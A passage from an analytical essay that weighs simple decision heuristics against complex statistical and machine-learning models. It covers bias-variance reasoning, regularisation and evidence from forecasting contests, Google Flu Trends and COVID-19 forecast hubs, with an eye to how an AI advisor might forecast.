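Regression fit the data best but made the worst predictions. Take-the-best led in prediction by only three percentage points, but experienced decision theorists had expected it to lose by five to ten.

Both halves of the data came from the same population, so this contest measures only out-of-sample error. Gigerenzer later set a stricter standard for the word "prediction", and the contest does not meet it. The results show that simple rules can do well when data are scarce, but not how they do when conditions change.

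Şimşek examined how often the helpful structures occur in 51 data sets, each with 3 to 21 cues. The benchmark was a linear rule fitted by a form of regression that penalises large weights, which makes it harder to beat than ordinary regression. Şimşek analysed the data once with the original numbers and once with each number replaced by "above" or "below" the median.

| Median across the 51 data sets | Original numbers | Yes/no cues |
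|---|---|---|
| Pairs with simple dominance | 16% | 54% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance | 62% | 89% |
| Pairs in which the first cue that differs gives the linear rule's answer | 85% | 96% |

Truly noncompensatory weights were rare, appearing in fewer than 1 percent of the fitted rules in 32 of the 51 data sets. The high agreement therefore came mostly from the options, which seldom conflicted in the way North and South do. In *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, Gigerenzer (2019) cites slightly higher medians from this work, 90 and 97 percent, and uses them to explain why simple heuristics can outperform linear models.

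Two features of the study weaken that conclusion. The one-cue rule took its cue order and directions from the linear rule instead of discovering them, and Şimşek notes that an actual heuristic might not find the same ones. Converting the cues to yes/no values also discarded information, which lowered the linear rule's average accuracy from 79 to 74 percent. Some of the extra agreement in the right-hand column therefore comes from weakening the linear rule.

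In 2008, Wübben and von Wangenheim tested the hiatus rule more realistically, by using it to predict what customers would do later. They compared it with the Pareto/NBD model, a standard marketing tool that assumes each customer buys at random moments, at a personal rate, until leaving for good without notice. The hiatus rule wrongly classified 23 percent of an airline's customers as active or inactive, compared with 26 percent for the model. For an apparel firm, the figures were 17 and 25 percent. For an online CD retailer, the two methods tied. The model was better at forecasting the total purchases of all customers.

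Gigerenzer regards this as a clear case of less information giving more accuracy, since the model uses everything the rule uses and more. But *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts*, a later study of four tasks including the identification of active customers, reports better results for the model's forecasts than for heuristics. A company choosing between the two should probably test both on its own customers.

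### Stronger opponents

A rule that beats an old method like multiple regression might still lose to a better learner. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, tested this on the German cities, using nine cues and the 6,806 ordered pairs that 83 cities give. They compared take-the-best with a small neural network, the decision-tree program C4.5, and two methods that judge a new pair by its similarity to remembered ones. Take-the-best was ahead when the methods had seen few pairs and slightly behind when they had seen most of them. All the methods performed similarly, and Chater and colleagues concluded that their results give no strong reason to prefer take-the-best as a model of how people think.

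Henry Brighton replied in 2006 that the test was unfair. Chater and colleagues had scored every method on all 6,806 pairs, including the ones it had learned from, which rewards memorising. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cases, take-the-best beat all its rivals at every sample size, and results were similar in most of the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest.

The reply answers Chater and colleagues, but it does little to support premise 3, that larger scale does not remove the advantage of simple rules. Their neural network had nine inputs and two hidden units, which makes about 20 adjustable weights, and its only information about Germany came from the pairs in its training set. A pretrained model has been trained on text about all 83 cities, including their populations, so it would not need to infer population from cues such as football teams. Comparisons in which every method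 starts without prior knowledge cannot settle how a simple rule compares with a model that has such knowledge.

### The toolbox objection

Members of the ecological rationality school describe the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" from which people select the heuristic that suits the task. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, list 12 tools, including the 1/N rule for dividing money equally among investments. Critics can object that with so many tools, somebody will always find one that would have worked. Suppose each of 12 useless rules has a 10 percent chance of beating a good model in a small test by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent.

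Neth and Gigerenzer make a similar charge against a rival school, led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which studies how heuristics mislead people. Psychologists of that school used the word "representativeness" to explain both why gamblers expect black after a run of reds and why basketball fans expect a player who has just scored several times to score again. Because the word is used to explain opposite expectations, it can't predict which one people will have.

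They argue that their own heuristics are different because each is an exact procedure. Anyone can write down what take-the-best predicts for North and South before the cases come in. That is a good defence of each rule, but the objection is about the choice among rules.

Gigerenzer answers this by stating the conditions beforehand. He recommends take-the-best over linear models when the weights are noncompensatory or when one option dominates the other, simply or cumulatively. But under these conditions, take-the-best and a linear rule with the same cue order give the same answer. An advisor can use the conditions to decide when to save effort, but they don't help with a pair like North and South, where the choice of rule matters. For such a pair, the advisor has to consider how many observations it has, how noisy they are and how far the cues overlap. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2021),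 in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, list these and several other properties that affect how well simple strategies do, including the number of options and whether the relation between cues and outcome is linear.

An advisor can measure some of these properties in advance, such as the number of observations it has and the correlations between its cues. But it can't measure the noise in a process that has just begun, and its past measurements may not apply after conditions change. The toolbox objection is therefore weakest in stable settings with small samples and strongest under the radical uncertainty in premise 2.

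### Who chose the rule?

The hiatus rule contains a single number, nine months, supplied by managers who had watched customers come and go for years. The rule therefore draws on a great deal of experience, while the fitted model had to learn from one company's purchase records. Comparing the two is not really a test of little information against much.

Human choices also helped take-the-best in the 1999 contest. Whoever compiled the data on Chicago schools had already selected a handful of facts plausibly related to dropout rates. A rule that uses only two or three cues may be good enough once someone has screened out the many bad ones.

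The school's defenders have a partial answer. In the 1999 contest, all the methods used the same cues, so the choice of cues cannot explain why take-the-best did better than regression. The researchers also ordered the cues by validities calculated from the training half of the data, so no expert supplied the order. Şimşek and Buckmann (2017), in *On Learning Decision Heuristics*, go further and learn the heuristics themselves from data, including a family of rules that has take-the-best and tallying as special cases. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) accept that the hiatus rule probably has a large systematic error, but point out that it leaves only one parameter to estimate.

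For an AI advisor, it does not matter whether a rule works because it is simple or because of the expert who set it, as long as the expert's experience still applies. An airline can use the managers' threshold without knowing how they arrived at it. In a new epidemic, nobody has relevant experience yet. The managers in Lombardy borrowed their intensive-care rate from China, and it proved far too low. A simple rule with a borrowed threshold can be wrong in the same way.

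### Learning the strategies from generated tasks

Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, object that ecological rationality relies on researchers to design each heuristic by hand. In their alternative, ecologically rational meta-learned inference, a neural network finds suitable strategies by training on realistic problems. A large language model first generates thousands of small prediction tasks, such as predicting people's weight from the calories they eat. The network then trains on these tasks until it can learn a new one from a few examples, without further changes to its parameters.

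For paired comparisons, the team generated three collections of about 7,000 tasks each. In the first, they asked the language model to list the cues in order of importance. In the second, every cue pointed in the same direction as the outcome. In the third, they gave no such instruction. They trained a separate network on each collection and measured how unequally it weighted the cues, using the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all weights are equal and rises as one cue dominates. For example, the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 have a coefficient of 0.38, and 5, 4, 3 and 1 have a coefficient of 0.25.

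The network trained on ranked cues had an average coefficient of 0.34, which the team interprets as relying on one reason, as take-the-best does. The network whose cues all pointed the same way had 0.07, which is close to tallying. The network with neither aid had 0.18 and used all its cues but weighted them unequally. In earlier experiments, people had switched strategies in the same way, depending on whether researchers told them the order of the cues, their directions or neither.

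These results suggest that simple heuristics and complex learned models are not strict alternatives. A neural network can learn to behave like take-the-best or tallying if its training tasks reward that behaviour, so an advisor might not need an external rule to defer to. But the researchers chose which collection of tasks each network trained on, so no single network had to infer whether its environment suited relying on one reason or weighting all reasons equally. They also judged the networks mainly by how closely they matched human choices, and did not test whether the networks would still predict well after the environment changed.

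## Why ignoring information can improve a prediction

In the 1999 contest, take-the-best used less than a third as many cues as multiple regression but predicted slightly better. Statisticians explain such results by splitting prediction error into parts. One part grows when a method is used to estimate more from the data than the data can support.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a hospital wants to forecast tomorrow's admissions. Let μ be its true daily average. Tomorrow's count is y = μ + ε, where ε is day-to-day variation with an average of zero and a variance of r. The forecast ŷ depends on which past days happen to be in the hospital's records. Let m be the average forecast the same method would give across all the records the hospital might have had. The error then has three parts:

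y − ŷ = ε + (μ − m) + (m − ŷ)

Now square both sides and take the average. The cross terms vanish, because tomorrow's variation is independent of past records and because ŷ equals m on average. This leaves

expected squared error = r + (μ − m)² + average of (ŷ − m)²

The first term is noise, which no method can remove. The second is squared bias, the error that would remain if we averaged the method's forecasts over endless sets of records. The third is variance, which measures how much the forecast depends on the particular records the hospital has. The three terms add up exactly only for squared error. Bias and variance also affect right-or-wrong predictions, such as which of two cities is larger, but they combine in a more complicated way.

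Suppose the hospital's true average is 54 admissions a day, the regional average is 50, and the noise variance is 100. Forecasting the mean of the hospital's own last n days has no bias and a variance of 100/n. Forecasting 50 every day has no variance and a squared bias of 16. The expected squared error is the noise variance plus these terms. With five days of records, it is 120 for the hospital's own mean and 116 for the regional average, so the hospital predicts better by ignoring its own data. With ten days, the error of its own mean falls to 110, and using the data is better. Conditions in this example are stable, so ignoring data can help even when nothing changes over time, if the data are scarce.

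Gigerenzer and Brighton make the same point with an artificial temperature record. The true yearly pattern is a cubic curve, and the forecaster sees 30 noisy readings. A quadratic curve is biased because it can't take the shape of a cubic, however many readings it is fitted to. A tenth-degree polynomial can take that shape but also follows the noise, and it predicts worse than the quadratic. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) explains how to measure bias and variance. One draws many samples, fits a curve to each and averages the curves. The bias is the gap between the average curve and the true one, and the variance is the scatter of the individual curves around their average. Measuring bias this way requires knowing the true curve, so an advisor can't do it for a real decision.

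The decomposition also explains how take-the-best can win. Practically any flexible method can reproduce take-the-best's answers, so Gigerenzer and Brighton reason that the heuristic has no advantage in bias and must win through lower variance. Variance shrinks as data accumulate, so this advantage often disappears. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed house-price data in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* and found that take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases but lost to it with 100.

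Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) think researchers worry too much about bias and too little about variance, a habit they call the "bias bias". They recommend reducing variance by ignoring weights, cues or the dependencies between cues. This is sound advice when data are scarce, but it is not specific to radical uncertainty, and an advisor with abundant relevant data has less reason to follow it.

### A level that drifts

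In a changing world, old observations can be out of date as well as noisy. Suppose the hospital's true level of admissions now follows a random walk, moving each day by a random step with mean zero and variance q. Each observation is the level plus noise of variance r, and the hospital forecasts tomorrow's observation as the mean of the last n observations. With n = 1, this is the recency heuristic.

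Noise contributes r from tomorrow's observation and r/n from the mean of the past ones. To find the contribution of drift, count how many of the n observations each step separates from tomorrow's level. The step from today to tomorrow comes after all n observations, so it enters the error in full. The step from yesterday to today comes after all but the latest one, so it enters with a weight of (n − 1)/n. The weights continue down to 1/n. The steps are independent, so their variances add:

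q × (1² + 2² + … + n²)/n² = q(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n)

The expected squared error is therefore

r(1 + 1/n) + q(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n)

As n grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The table gives the total for r = 1 under fast drift and under slow drift.

| Observations averaged | Error with q = 4 | Error with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (recency heuristic) | 6.0 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 1.22 |
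| 17 | 25.8 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 69.7 | 1.19 |

When the level moves fast, averaging in even yesterday's value makes the forecast worse than using the latest value alone. When it moves slowly, the recency heuristic, which uses only the latest value, has almost twice the error of the 17-day mean, though averaging over 50 days goes back too far. The best number of days to average is close to √(3r/q + ½), where r is the variance of the noise in each observation and q is the variance of the level's daily change. The latest value alone is more accurate than any longer average when q is more than twice r.

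The drift term is similar to squared bias. If the level has been rising, a mean of old values will be too low, and collecting more old values makes this worse.

### A filter that learns how fast things change

A plain mean gives each of its n observations the same weight. A forecaster can do better by giving recent ones more:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (latest observation − old estimate)

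K is a number between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 gives the recency heuristic. If r and q are known and constant, the best long-run value is

K = P/(P + r), where P = [q + √(q² + 4qr)]/2

The forecast error is then P + r. Engineers call this method a Kalman filter. With r = 1 and q = 4, K is 0.83 and the error is 5.83, slightly below the recency heuristic's 6.0. With r still at 1 and q = 0.01, K is about 0.10 and the error is 1.11, compared with 2.01 for the heuristic.

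A filter can also learn q from the observations. The change from one observation to the next has a variance of q + 2r. Two successive changes have a covariance of −r, because the same noise that raises one change lowers the next. With a long record, the filter can therefore estimate both q and r. If q is stable, a filter that learns it will eventually predict at least as well as the recency heuristic, and better if there is any noise. With a short record, its estimate of q is uncertain, and the heuristic may predict better at first.

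So a changing world justifies the recency heuristic only if the rate of change can't be learned. Suppose a filter has learned that q is 0.01, and q suddenly jumps to 4. If the filter keeps its old K, its error climbs to about 23, while the heuristic's is 6.0. The heuristic stays ahead until the filter adapts. But a filter that had seen many such jumps could also learn how often they occur and react at the first large error. So although the heuristic beat Google Flu Trends, a model that tracked the pace of change might have beaten both.

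Even if q can't be learned, the recency heuristic may not be the best fallback. A filter with K fixed at 0.83 predicts better than the heuristic for every value of q up to about 9.7 times r. An advisor who knows only that daily steps are not enormous compared with the noise can therefore improve on the heuristic without estimating q. A filter with a fixed K is also a simple rule, so this is an objection to the recency heuristic, not to simple rules in general.

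### Heuristics as extreme priors

The hospital with five days of records need not choose between its own mean and the regional average. If it gives its own mean a weight of w and the regional figure the rest, the error beyond noise is

16(1 − w)² + 20w²

A plain average of the two (w = 0.5) lowers this to 9, compared with 16 for the regional figure alone and 20 for the hospital's own mean. Any w between 0 and 0.89 beats both, so the hospital doesn't need to know the ideal weight.

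Statisticians call this kind of pull towards a default value regularisation. In ridge regression, a common form, one chooses the cue weights that minimise

squared error on past data + θ × (sum of squared weights)

A larger θ pulls the weights closer to zero. Bayesians interpret the penalty as a prior belief that the weights are small, and a larger θ as a stronger belief.

Parpart and colleagues proved that tallying and take-the-best are limits of Bayesian regression models as the prior becomes infinitely strong. For tallying, they assume that the forecaster knows which way each cue points. As the prior strengthens, all the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach one. The choice between two options depends only on the sign of the weighted total, so in the limit the model gives the same answer as counting cues. For take-the-best, they use a prior that suppresses information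 about how the cues overlap. In the limit, the model rates each cue by its validity alone, and deciding by the strongest cue then reproduces take-the-best. When the prior has no strength, both models are ordinary regression.

Parpart and colleagues then tested priors of every strength on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best on all 20. They conclude that ignoring information is rarely if ever optimal, and that heuristics do well because they approximate a prior that suits the environment. Ordinary regression also beat tallying when both methods were given the direction of every cue, so some of tallying's earlier advantage may have come from regression getting directions wrong in small samples.

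This is a serious challenge to premise 2, because it suggests that simple rules were usually compared with poorly regularised models. But the argument that more information always helps assumes a correctly specified model, meaning one whose assumptions include the process that generates the data, and nobody can guarantee that under radical uncertainty. The experiments also show only that some intermediate strength of regularisation would have been best, whereas an advisor has to choose a strength before seeing the outcomes.

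Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, reduce the damage from a bad choice by replacing zero with a heuristic as the default:

squared error on past data + θ × (sum of squared gaps between the weights and the heuristic's weights)

They trained these models on 50 comparisons from each of the same 20 data sets. When θ was very large, the accuracy of standard ridge regression fell to chance because its weights were almost zero. The new models fell back on tallying or take-the-best and stayed reasonably accurate. A default made by shuffling the weights from ordinary regression did not preserve accuracy in this way, so the heuristic's content matters. The result counts against premise 5, at least when new cases resemble the old ones, since an advisor can build a rule into its model and let the data correct it.

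### More parameters than data

As parameters are added to a model, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as the traditional account of overfitting predicts. But the error can fall again once parameters far outnumber observations. Machine-learning researchers call this pattern double descent.

In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) illustrate how a model's complexity affects its predictions by fitting polynomials to noisy data from a cubic curve. A straight line is too rigid and a polynomial of degree 20 swings wildly, but a cubic and a polynomial of degree 1,000 both predict well. As the degree rises, bias keeps falling, while variance rises and then falls.

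The explanation is how a computer picks among solutions. Suppose a model has two weights and the data determine only their sum, which is 2. The pairs 100 and −98 and 1 and 1 both fit perfectly. Many common fitting procedures favour small weights, and the smallest pair here is 1 and 1. A model with a huge number of parameters has many perfect fits, and the procedure can find a smooth one. Researchers call this implicit regularisation because nobody wrote a penalty into the model.

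A parameter count is therefore a poor guide to variance, which weakens any argument that a pretrained model must overfit because it has billions of parameters. Some finance researchers describe a similar "virtue of complexity" in forecasting stock returns, though others dispute it. But low variance doesn't protect a model from a change in the process it predicts. Dubova and colleagues say it is still an open question how well such models generalise to entirely new settings, which is what matters for premise 3.

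In the paper, Gigerenzer and 14 coauthors conclude that parsimony is not a universal guide to good models and that complex models are sometimes essential. They distinguish models with few components from models that can fit only a few patterns. The second kind of parsimony improves predictions when the constraints rest on reliable assumptions. Assuming that an untested drug has no effect is sensible if most such drugs do nothing, but assuming that aspirin has no side effects would be a mistake. They see little evidence that complex models beat ones with a few important variables at predicting recidivism or the futures of fragile families, two of Gigerenzer's standard examples.

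They also reject the idea that small data sets always call for small models. Models with many parameters can sometimes find reliable patterns in few observations, and climate scientists combine many different models. They suggest training a complex model first and then compressing it into a simple one, which can be more accurate than a simple model learned directly from the data. An advisor could use this method to produce a simple rule that people can check, although the rule would inherit any errors the complex model had learned.

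### Can extra inference do harm?

Bias and variance explain why a badly tuned method can suffer from extra information. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) argues that extra inference can harm even an agent that reasons well, if it doesn't know how reliable its evidence is. The argument uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to minimise expected free energy. This quantity depends on how well the expected outcomes match the agent's preferences and on how its beliefs change.

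In Bogdan's model, the agent estimates an unknown state s from up to K cues. A single unknown number, τ, scales the precision of all its evidence, where precision is the inverse of variance. Each new cue cₖ carries information about both s and τ. Bogdan writes the resulting reduction in expected free energy as

I(s; cₖ | earlier cues) − I(τ; cₖ | earlier cues)

Here I(s; cₖ | earlier cues) is the amount of information about s that the agent expects from the new cue, given what it already knows. This gain shrinks as cues accumulate. By the theorem, if the agent's initial uncertainty about τ is above a threshold, the second term eventually exceeds the first, and the agent should stop before using all K cues. In simulations with 30 cues, it was best to use all 30 when τ had a variance of 0.05, and to stop after the fifth when the variance was 2.

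The result depends on treating information about τ as a penalty, which is odd because an agent that learns its evidence is unreliable can act more cautiously. Bogdan starts from a formula in which both kinds of learning raise expected free energy, so giving them opposite signs is a further substantive choice. Bogdan acknowledges that the result would not hold if the agent were judged by expected utility, meaning the average value of its outcomes. The theorem therefore doesn't show that extra cues make forecasts less accurate or decisions worse.

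Free information cannot hurt an ordinary Bayesian on average, because they can always ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* calls this Good's principle, after the statistician I. J. Good, and notes that it fails in some strategic situations and for some decision-makers with imprecise probabilities.

The second exception is more relevant to radical uncertainty. Suppose an official has no idea whether a new virus has reached a city, so any probability from 0 to 1 seems possible. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the official can take a bet that wins €3 on heads and loses €1 on tails, which is worth €1 on average. An informant who knows both facts then says only that the coin shows heads if the virus has arrived and tails if it has not. The probability of heads now equals the unknown probability that the virus has arrived, so it too can be anything from 0 to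 1, and an official who follows maximin will refuse the bet. The opposite message would have had the same effect, so by the standards the official held before the message, it would have been better not to listen. Bogdan's theorem doesn't use this mechanism, because its agent starts with precise probabilities for τ.

Bogdan also proves that the agent's choices match take-the-best exactly if the cues' log-odds, log(v/(1 − v)) for a cue of validity v, are noncompensatory. Validities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 qualify, with log-odds of about 2.94, 1.39 and 0.62. But with such weights, adding up all the cues gives the same choices, so the extra cues are useless rather than harmful. In a simpler version of the model with yes/no cues, stopping after exactly one cue was best in only 40 of 1,875 combinations of settings.

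Bogdan tested a related prediction on seven language models by varying how long they reasoned before answering. On questions that included one-off forecasts, strategic situations and open-ended dilemmas, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points (95 percent credible interval 8 to 26). It did not lower accuracy on control questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the more capable mid-sized and large models, less certain in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. This result is a reason to limit deliberation on some questions, although "accuracy" on an ethical dilemma depends on which answers the scorers accept. It is only weak evidence for ignoring cues, because reasoning for longer does not change the evidence a model has.

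## Simple and complex methods in time-series forecasting

In theory, simple rules should forecast better than complex methods when data are scarce or when a process changes at a rate nobody can learn. Forecasting contests test this on time series, which are repeated measurements of one quantity, such as a shop's weekly sales. Entrants submit forecasts without knowing the outcomes, so they cannot choose a method after seeing which one worked best.

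### The Makridakis competitions

In 1979, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 time series and found that simple methods predicted better than complex ones. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that the comments published with the 1979 paper showed more disbelief than curiosity. Makridakis responded with open competitions in which critics could enter their own methods.

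The first competition, M1, covered 1,001 series in 1982. M2, which was smaller, let forecasters use their judgment and inside information from companies. M3 covered 3,003 series in 2000. In all three, complex statistical methods did no better on the whole than simple ones. Many strong entries were forms of exponential smoothing, which moves the last estimate part of the way towards the newest observation. The filter with a fixed K that tracked the drifting level of hospital admissions works the same way. The best method in M3, Theta, amounts to exponential smoothing with a trend added.

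In 2015, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complexity raised the error by 27 percent on average. But the papers were not a random sample, because Green and Armstrong included those from a special journal issue on simplicity in forecasting, which they were introducing. They also counted a method as simple if decision-makers could easily understand it, which is not the same as having few parameters. Averaging percentages can also exaggerate the harm. If a complex method doubles the error in one study and halves it in another, the changes of +100 and −50 percent average +25 percent.

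A hybrid method by Slawek Smyl of Uber won the M4 forecasting competition, held in 2018 with 100,000 series. For each series, exponential smoothing estimated the level and seasonal pattern, and a neural network trained on thousands of other series predicted the rest. The hybrid's error was almost 10 percent lower than that of the benchmark, which averaged forecasts from three kinds of exponential smoothing. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than the benchmark. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite M4 as further support for simple methods. The results of those six entries fit that interpretation, but the winner's result does not.

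The M5 competition favoured complexity more clearly. *M5 accuracy competition* (2022) reports that teams had to forecast 42,840 series of Walmart sales, ranging from single products in single stores to company totals. The winner averaged several models made of gradient-boosted trees. Such a model adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. The winner's error was about 22 percent lower than that of the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. However, only about 7.5 percent of the more than 5,500 teams beat that benchmark, so a company that picked one of the other entries at random would probably have done better with smoothing.

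The main difference from the early contests was that forecasters could learn from many related series at once. In M1 and M3, they usually fitted each method to one short series at a time. Walmart's products share stores, holidays and shoppers, and the organisers supplied prices and a calendar of events. Suppose a product's sales rise before Christmas by an amount that varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Five years of data give the average rise with a standard error of about 9 points (20/√5). If 1,000 products have the same average rise and vary independently, pooling their data reduces the standard error to about 0.3 points (20/√5,000). A model that learns from all the products can therefore include much more detail before variance becomes a problem.

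This advantage disappears when all the series change together. If the errors specific to each product have variance s, and an error shared by every product has variance c, the average over N products has an error variance of c + s/N, which never falls below c. M5 tested forecasts on 28 ordinary days in May and June 2016. In March 2020, when shoppers everywhere changed their habits within weeks, thousands of related series would have been little more useful than one for predicting the change. Pretrained forecasting models extend the pooling to series from many fields. In *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, Chen and Wang (2026) regard nonstationarity, or change in a process's statistical regularities, as the problem on which econometrics can help modern methods most.

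### Google Flu Trends

The CDC publishes the share of US doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but each week's figure comes out six days after the week ends. In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends to estimate the figure sooner. Its engineers chose 45 of 50 million search queries whose frequency had tracked the CDC's figures and combined them in a linear model. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 and 2008, where its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

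A high correlation does not rule out large errors. Estimates of 2, 3 and 4 percent correlate perfectly with true values of 6, 7 and 8 percent.

Google Flu Trends was trained on data from years in which flu was common in winter and rare in summer. When swine flu spread in the spring and summer of 2009, its estimates were too low. Google then increased the number of search terms to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50 percent, possibly because news reports prompted healthy people to search for information about flu. Both episodes involved a concept shift, meaning that the relation between searches and illness had changed. Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014 and closed the service in 2015.

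Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with the recency heuristic for every week from March 2007 to August 2015. The heuristic's mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, and Google's was 0.38. These numbers make the heuristic look more accurate than it would have been in practice, because they are based on CDC's final figures, which include reports that doctors sent in late. With the figures available at the time, which are missing for some summer and autumn weeks, the errors were 0.27 for the heuristic and 0.42 for Google.

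A linear regression on last week's figure, with two parameters updated every week, did better than both, with an error of 0.24. But the median weekly ratio of its error to the heuristic's was 1.20, so the heuristic was more accurate in at least half of the weeks. The regression probably had a lower overall error because it avoided the heuristic's largest misses. Another simple rule, predicting the figure from the same time a year earlier, had an error of 0.73, almost twice Google's, so an advisor would have done better to use Google's model than to defer to this rule.

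The recency heuristic also had information that Google's model lacked: last week's official figure, which was its only input. The two methods therefore differed in their data as well as their complexity, and much of the heuristic's lead may come from having better data. Isolating the effect of complexity would require giving both kinds of data to a complex model.

### Combining searches with official reports

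Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, did this with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were Google's estimates for the current week and the three before it, plus the three latest official figures. The correction reduced the mean squared error of Google's estimates by 44 percent overall, and by 80 percent in the 2012–13 season, when Google made its worst errors. The corrected estimates were closer to CDC's final figures than CDC's first release for the same week, which came out several days later. They also improved forecasts for the following one to four weeks in eight of the ten US regions. Kandula and Shaman point out that Google's developers had proposed the system as a supplement to official reports rather than a replacement.

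In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou went back to the individual search terms. Their model, ARGO, is a regression on past official figures, including those from earlier seasons, and on up to 100 search terms. A penalty sets most weights to zero, so the model keeps an average of only 14 search terms each week. ARGO also re-estimates its weights every week from the latest two years of data, so it can drop search terms that no longer track illness.

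The table gives each method's mean absolute error as a multiple of the recency heuristic's, for March 2009 to July 2015 and for two difficult episodes within that period.

| Method | Whole period | Swine flu, 2009 | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency heuristic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Regression on the last three official figures | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| The same regression plus Google's estimate | 0.89 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
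| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Google Flu Trends | 1.83 | 0.78 | 5.03 |

The swine flu column is the most relevant to premise 2, because the recency heuristic should excel when conditions are unstable, as in an outbreak of a new strain outside the usual season. But ARGO's error was 42 percent lower than the heuristic's. In the first week of the outbreak, ARGO's estimate was too low because there had been little flu in May in past seasons. By the following week, ARGO had shifted some weight from the seasonal pattern to the searches. It kept up with the change by learning from its latest errors, as an adaptive filter can.

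Yang and colleagues built ARGO after the events, knowing where Google had failed, so a live test would have been harder. The two rows that use Google's estimates may also be too favourable for 2009, because Google revised its model after the outbreak. However, ARGO's results barely changed when Yang and colleagues gave it only the official figures available in each week.

### COVID-19 forecasts against a flat line

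During the pandemic, researchers set up forecast hubs, where dozens of teams submitted predictions every week in a common format. Each hub combined the submissions into an ensemble, usually by taking the median. The US hub compared forecasts with a flat baseline, which applies the recency heuristic to each of the next four weeks and adds a range based on past weekly changes.

The hubs score whole ranges, not just single numbers. Suppose a team gives an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its score is

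(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

and lower is better. For an 80 percent interval from 100 to 140 deaths, α is 0.2. The score is 40 if the outcome is 120 and 40 + 10 × 10 = 140 if the outcome is 150. The weighted interval score averages such scores over several intervals and adds a term for the error of the median. It therefore penalises both vague forecasts and overconfident ones.

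For deaths, most models beat the flat baseline. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 US models, including the baseline, over 79 weeks. The ensemble's score was 39 percent better than the baseline's. Only 11 models beat the baseline one week ahead, but 19 beat it four weeks ahead. Every model's error grew at longer horizons, but the baseline became easier to beat because deaths had more time to move away from last week's level.

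Case forecasts did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for states and territories. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for forecasts four weeks ahead, about two-thirds of models failed to beat a constant count and a third failed to beat a straight-line trend. In *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, even the ensemble failed to beat the flat baseline for cases three and four weeks ahead, though it clearly beat that baseline for deaths. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) found that, across 32 countries, the ensemble's performance declined with the horizon for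 cases but stayed stable for deaths.

This is probably because deaths follow reported cases by weeks, so forecasters can use case counts to anticipate much of the change in deaths. Cases have no comparably reliable early signal. Because the two targets came from the same epidemic and often from the same teams, it is more useful for an advisor to ask whether any available data change before the quantity it has to predict than to ask the broader question of how unstable the world is.

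In September 2021, the organisers of the US hub removed the harder forecasts from the main ensemble, namely those for cases beyond one week and hospitalisations beyond 14 days, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts that December, as the Omicron variant spread. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95 percent intervals for most places at every horizon.

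Lopez and colleagues explain why a flat-line forecast could beat those of sophisticated teams even while cases were rising or falling quickly. The line itself was a poor prediction at such times, but the range around it was wide, while most teams' ranges were far too narrow. This supports premise 2 only in part, because the flat line's advantage came from allowing for more uncertainty, and forecasters could widen a complex model's ranges without giving up its other information.

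The US ensemble still beat the baseline for cases on average, both when cases were rising and when they were falling. It combines many complex models by a very simple rule, taking the median of their forecasts. The hub also tried weighting the models by their past accuracy, but this did no better, probably because there was little past performance to learn from and teams joined and left. Simplicity therefore helped in choosing the weights, much as tallying can beat regression when data are scarce. This comparison counts against premise 5, because an advisor that replaced the ensemble with the flat baseline would usually have given worse forecasts.

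### Forecasting programs written by AI

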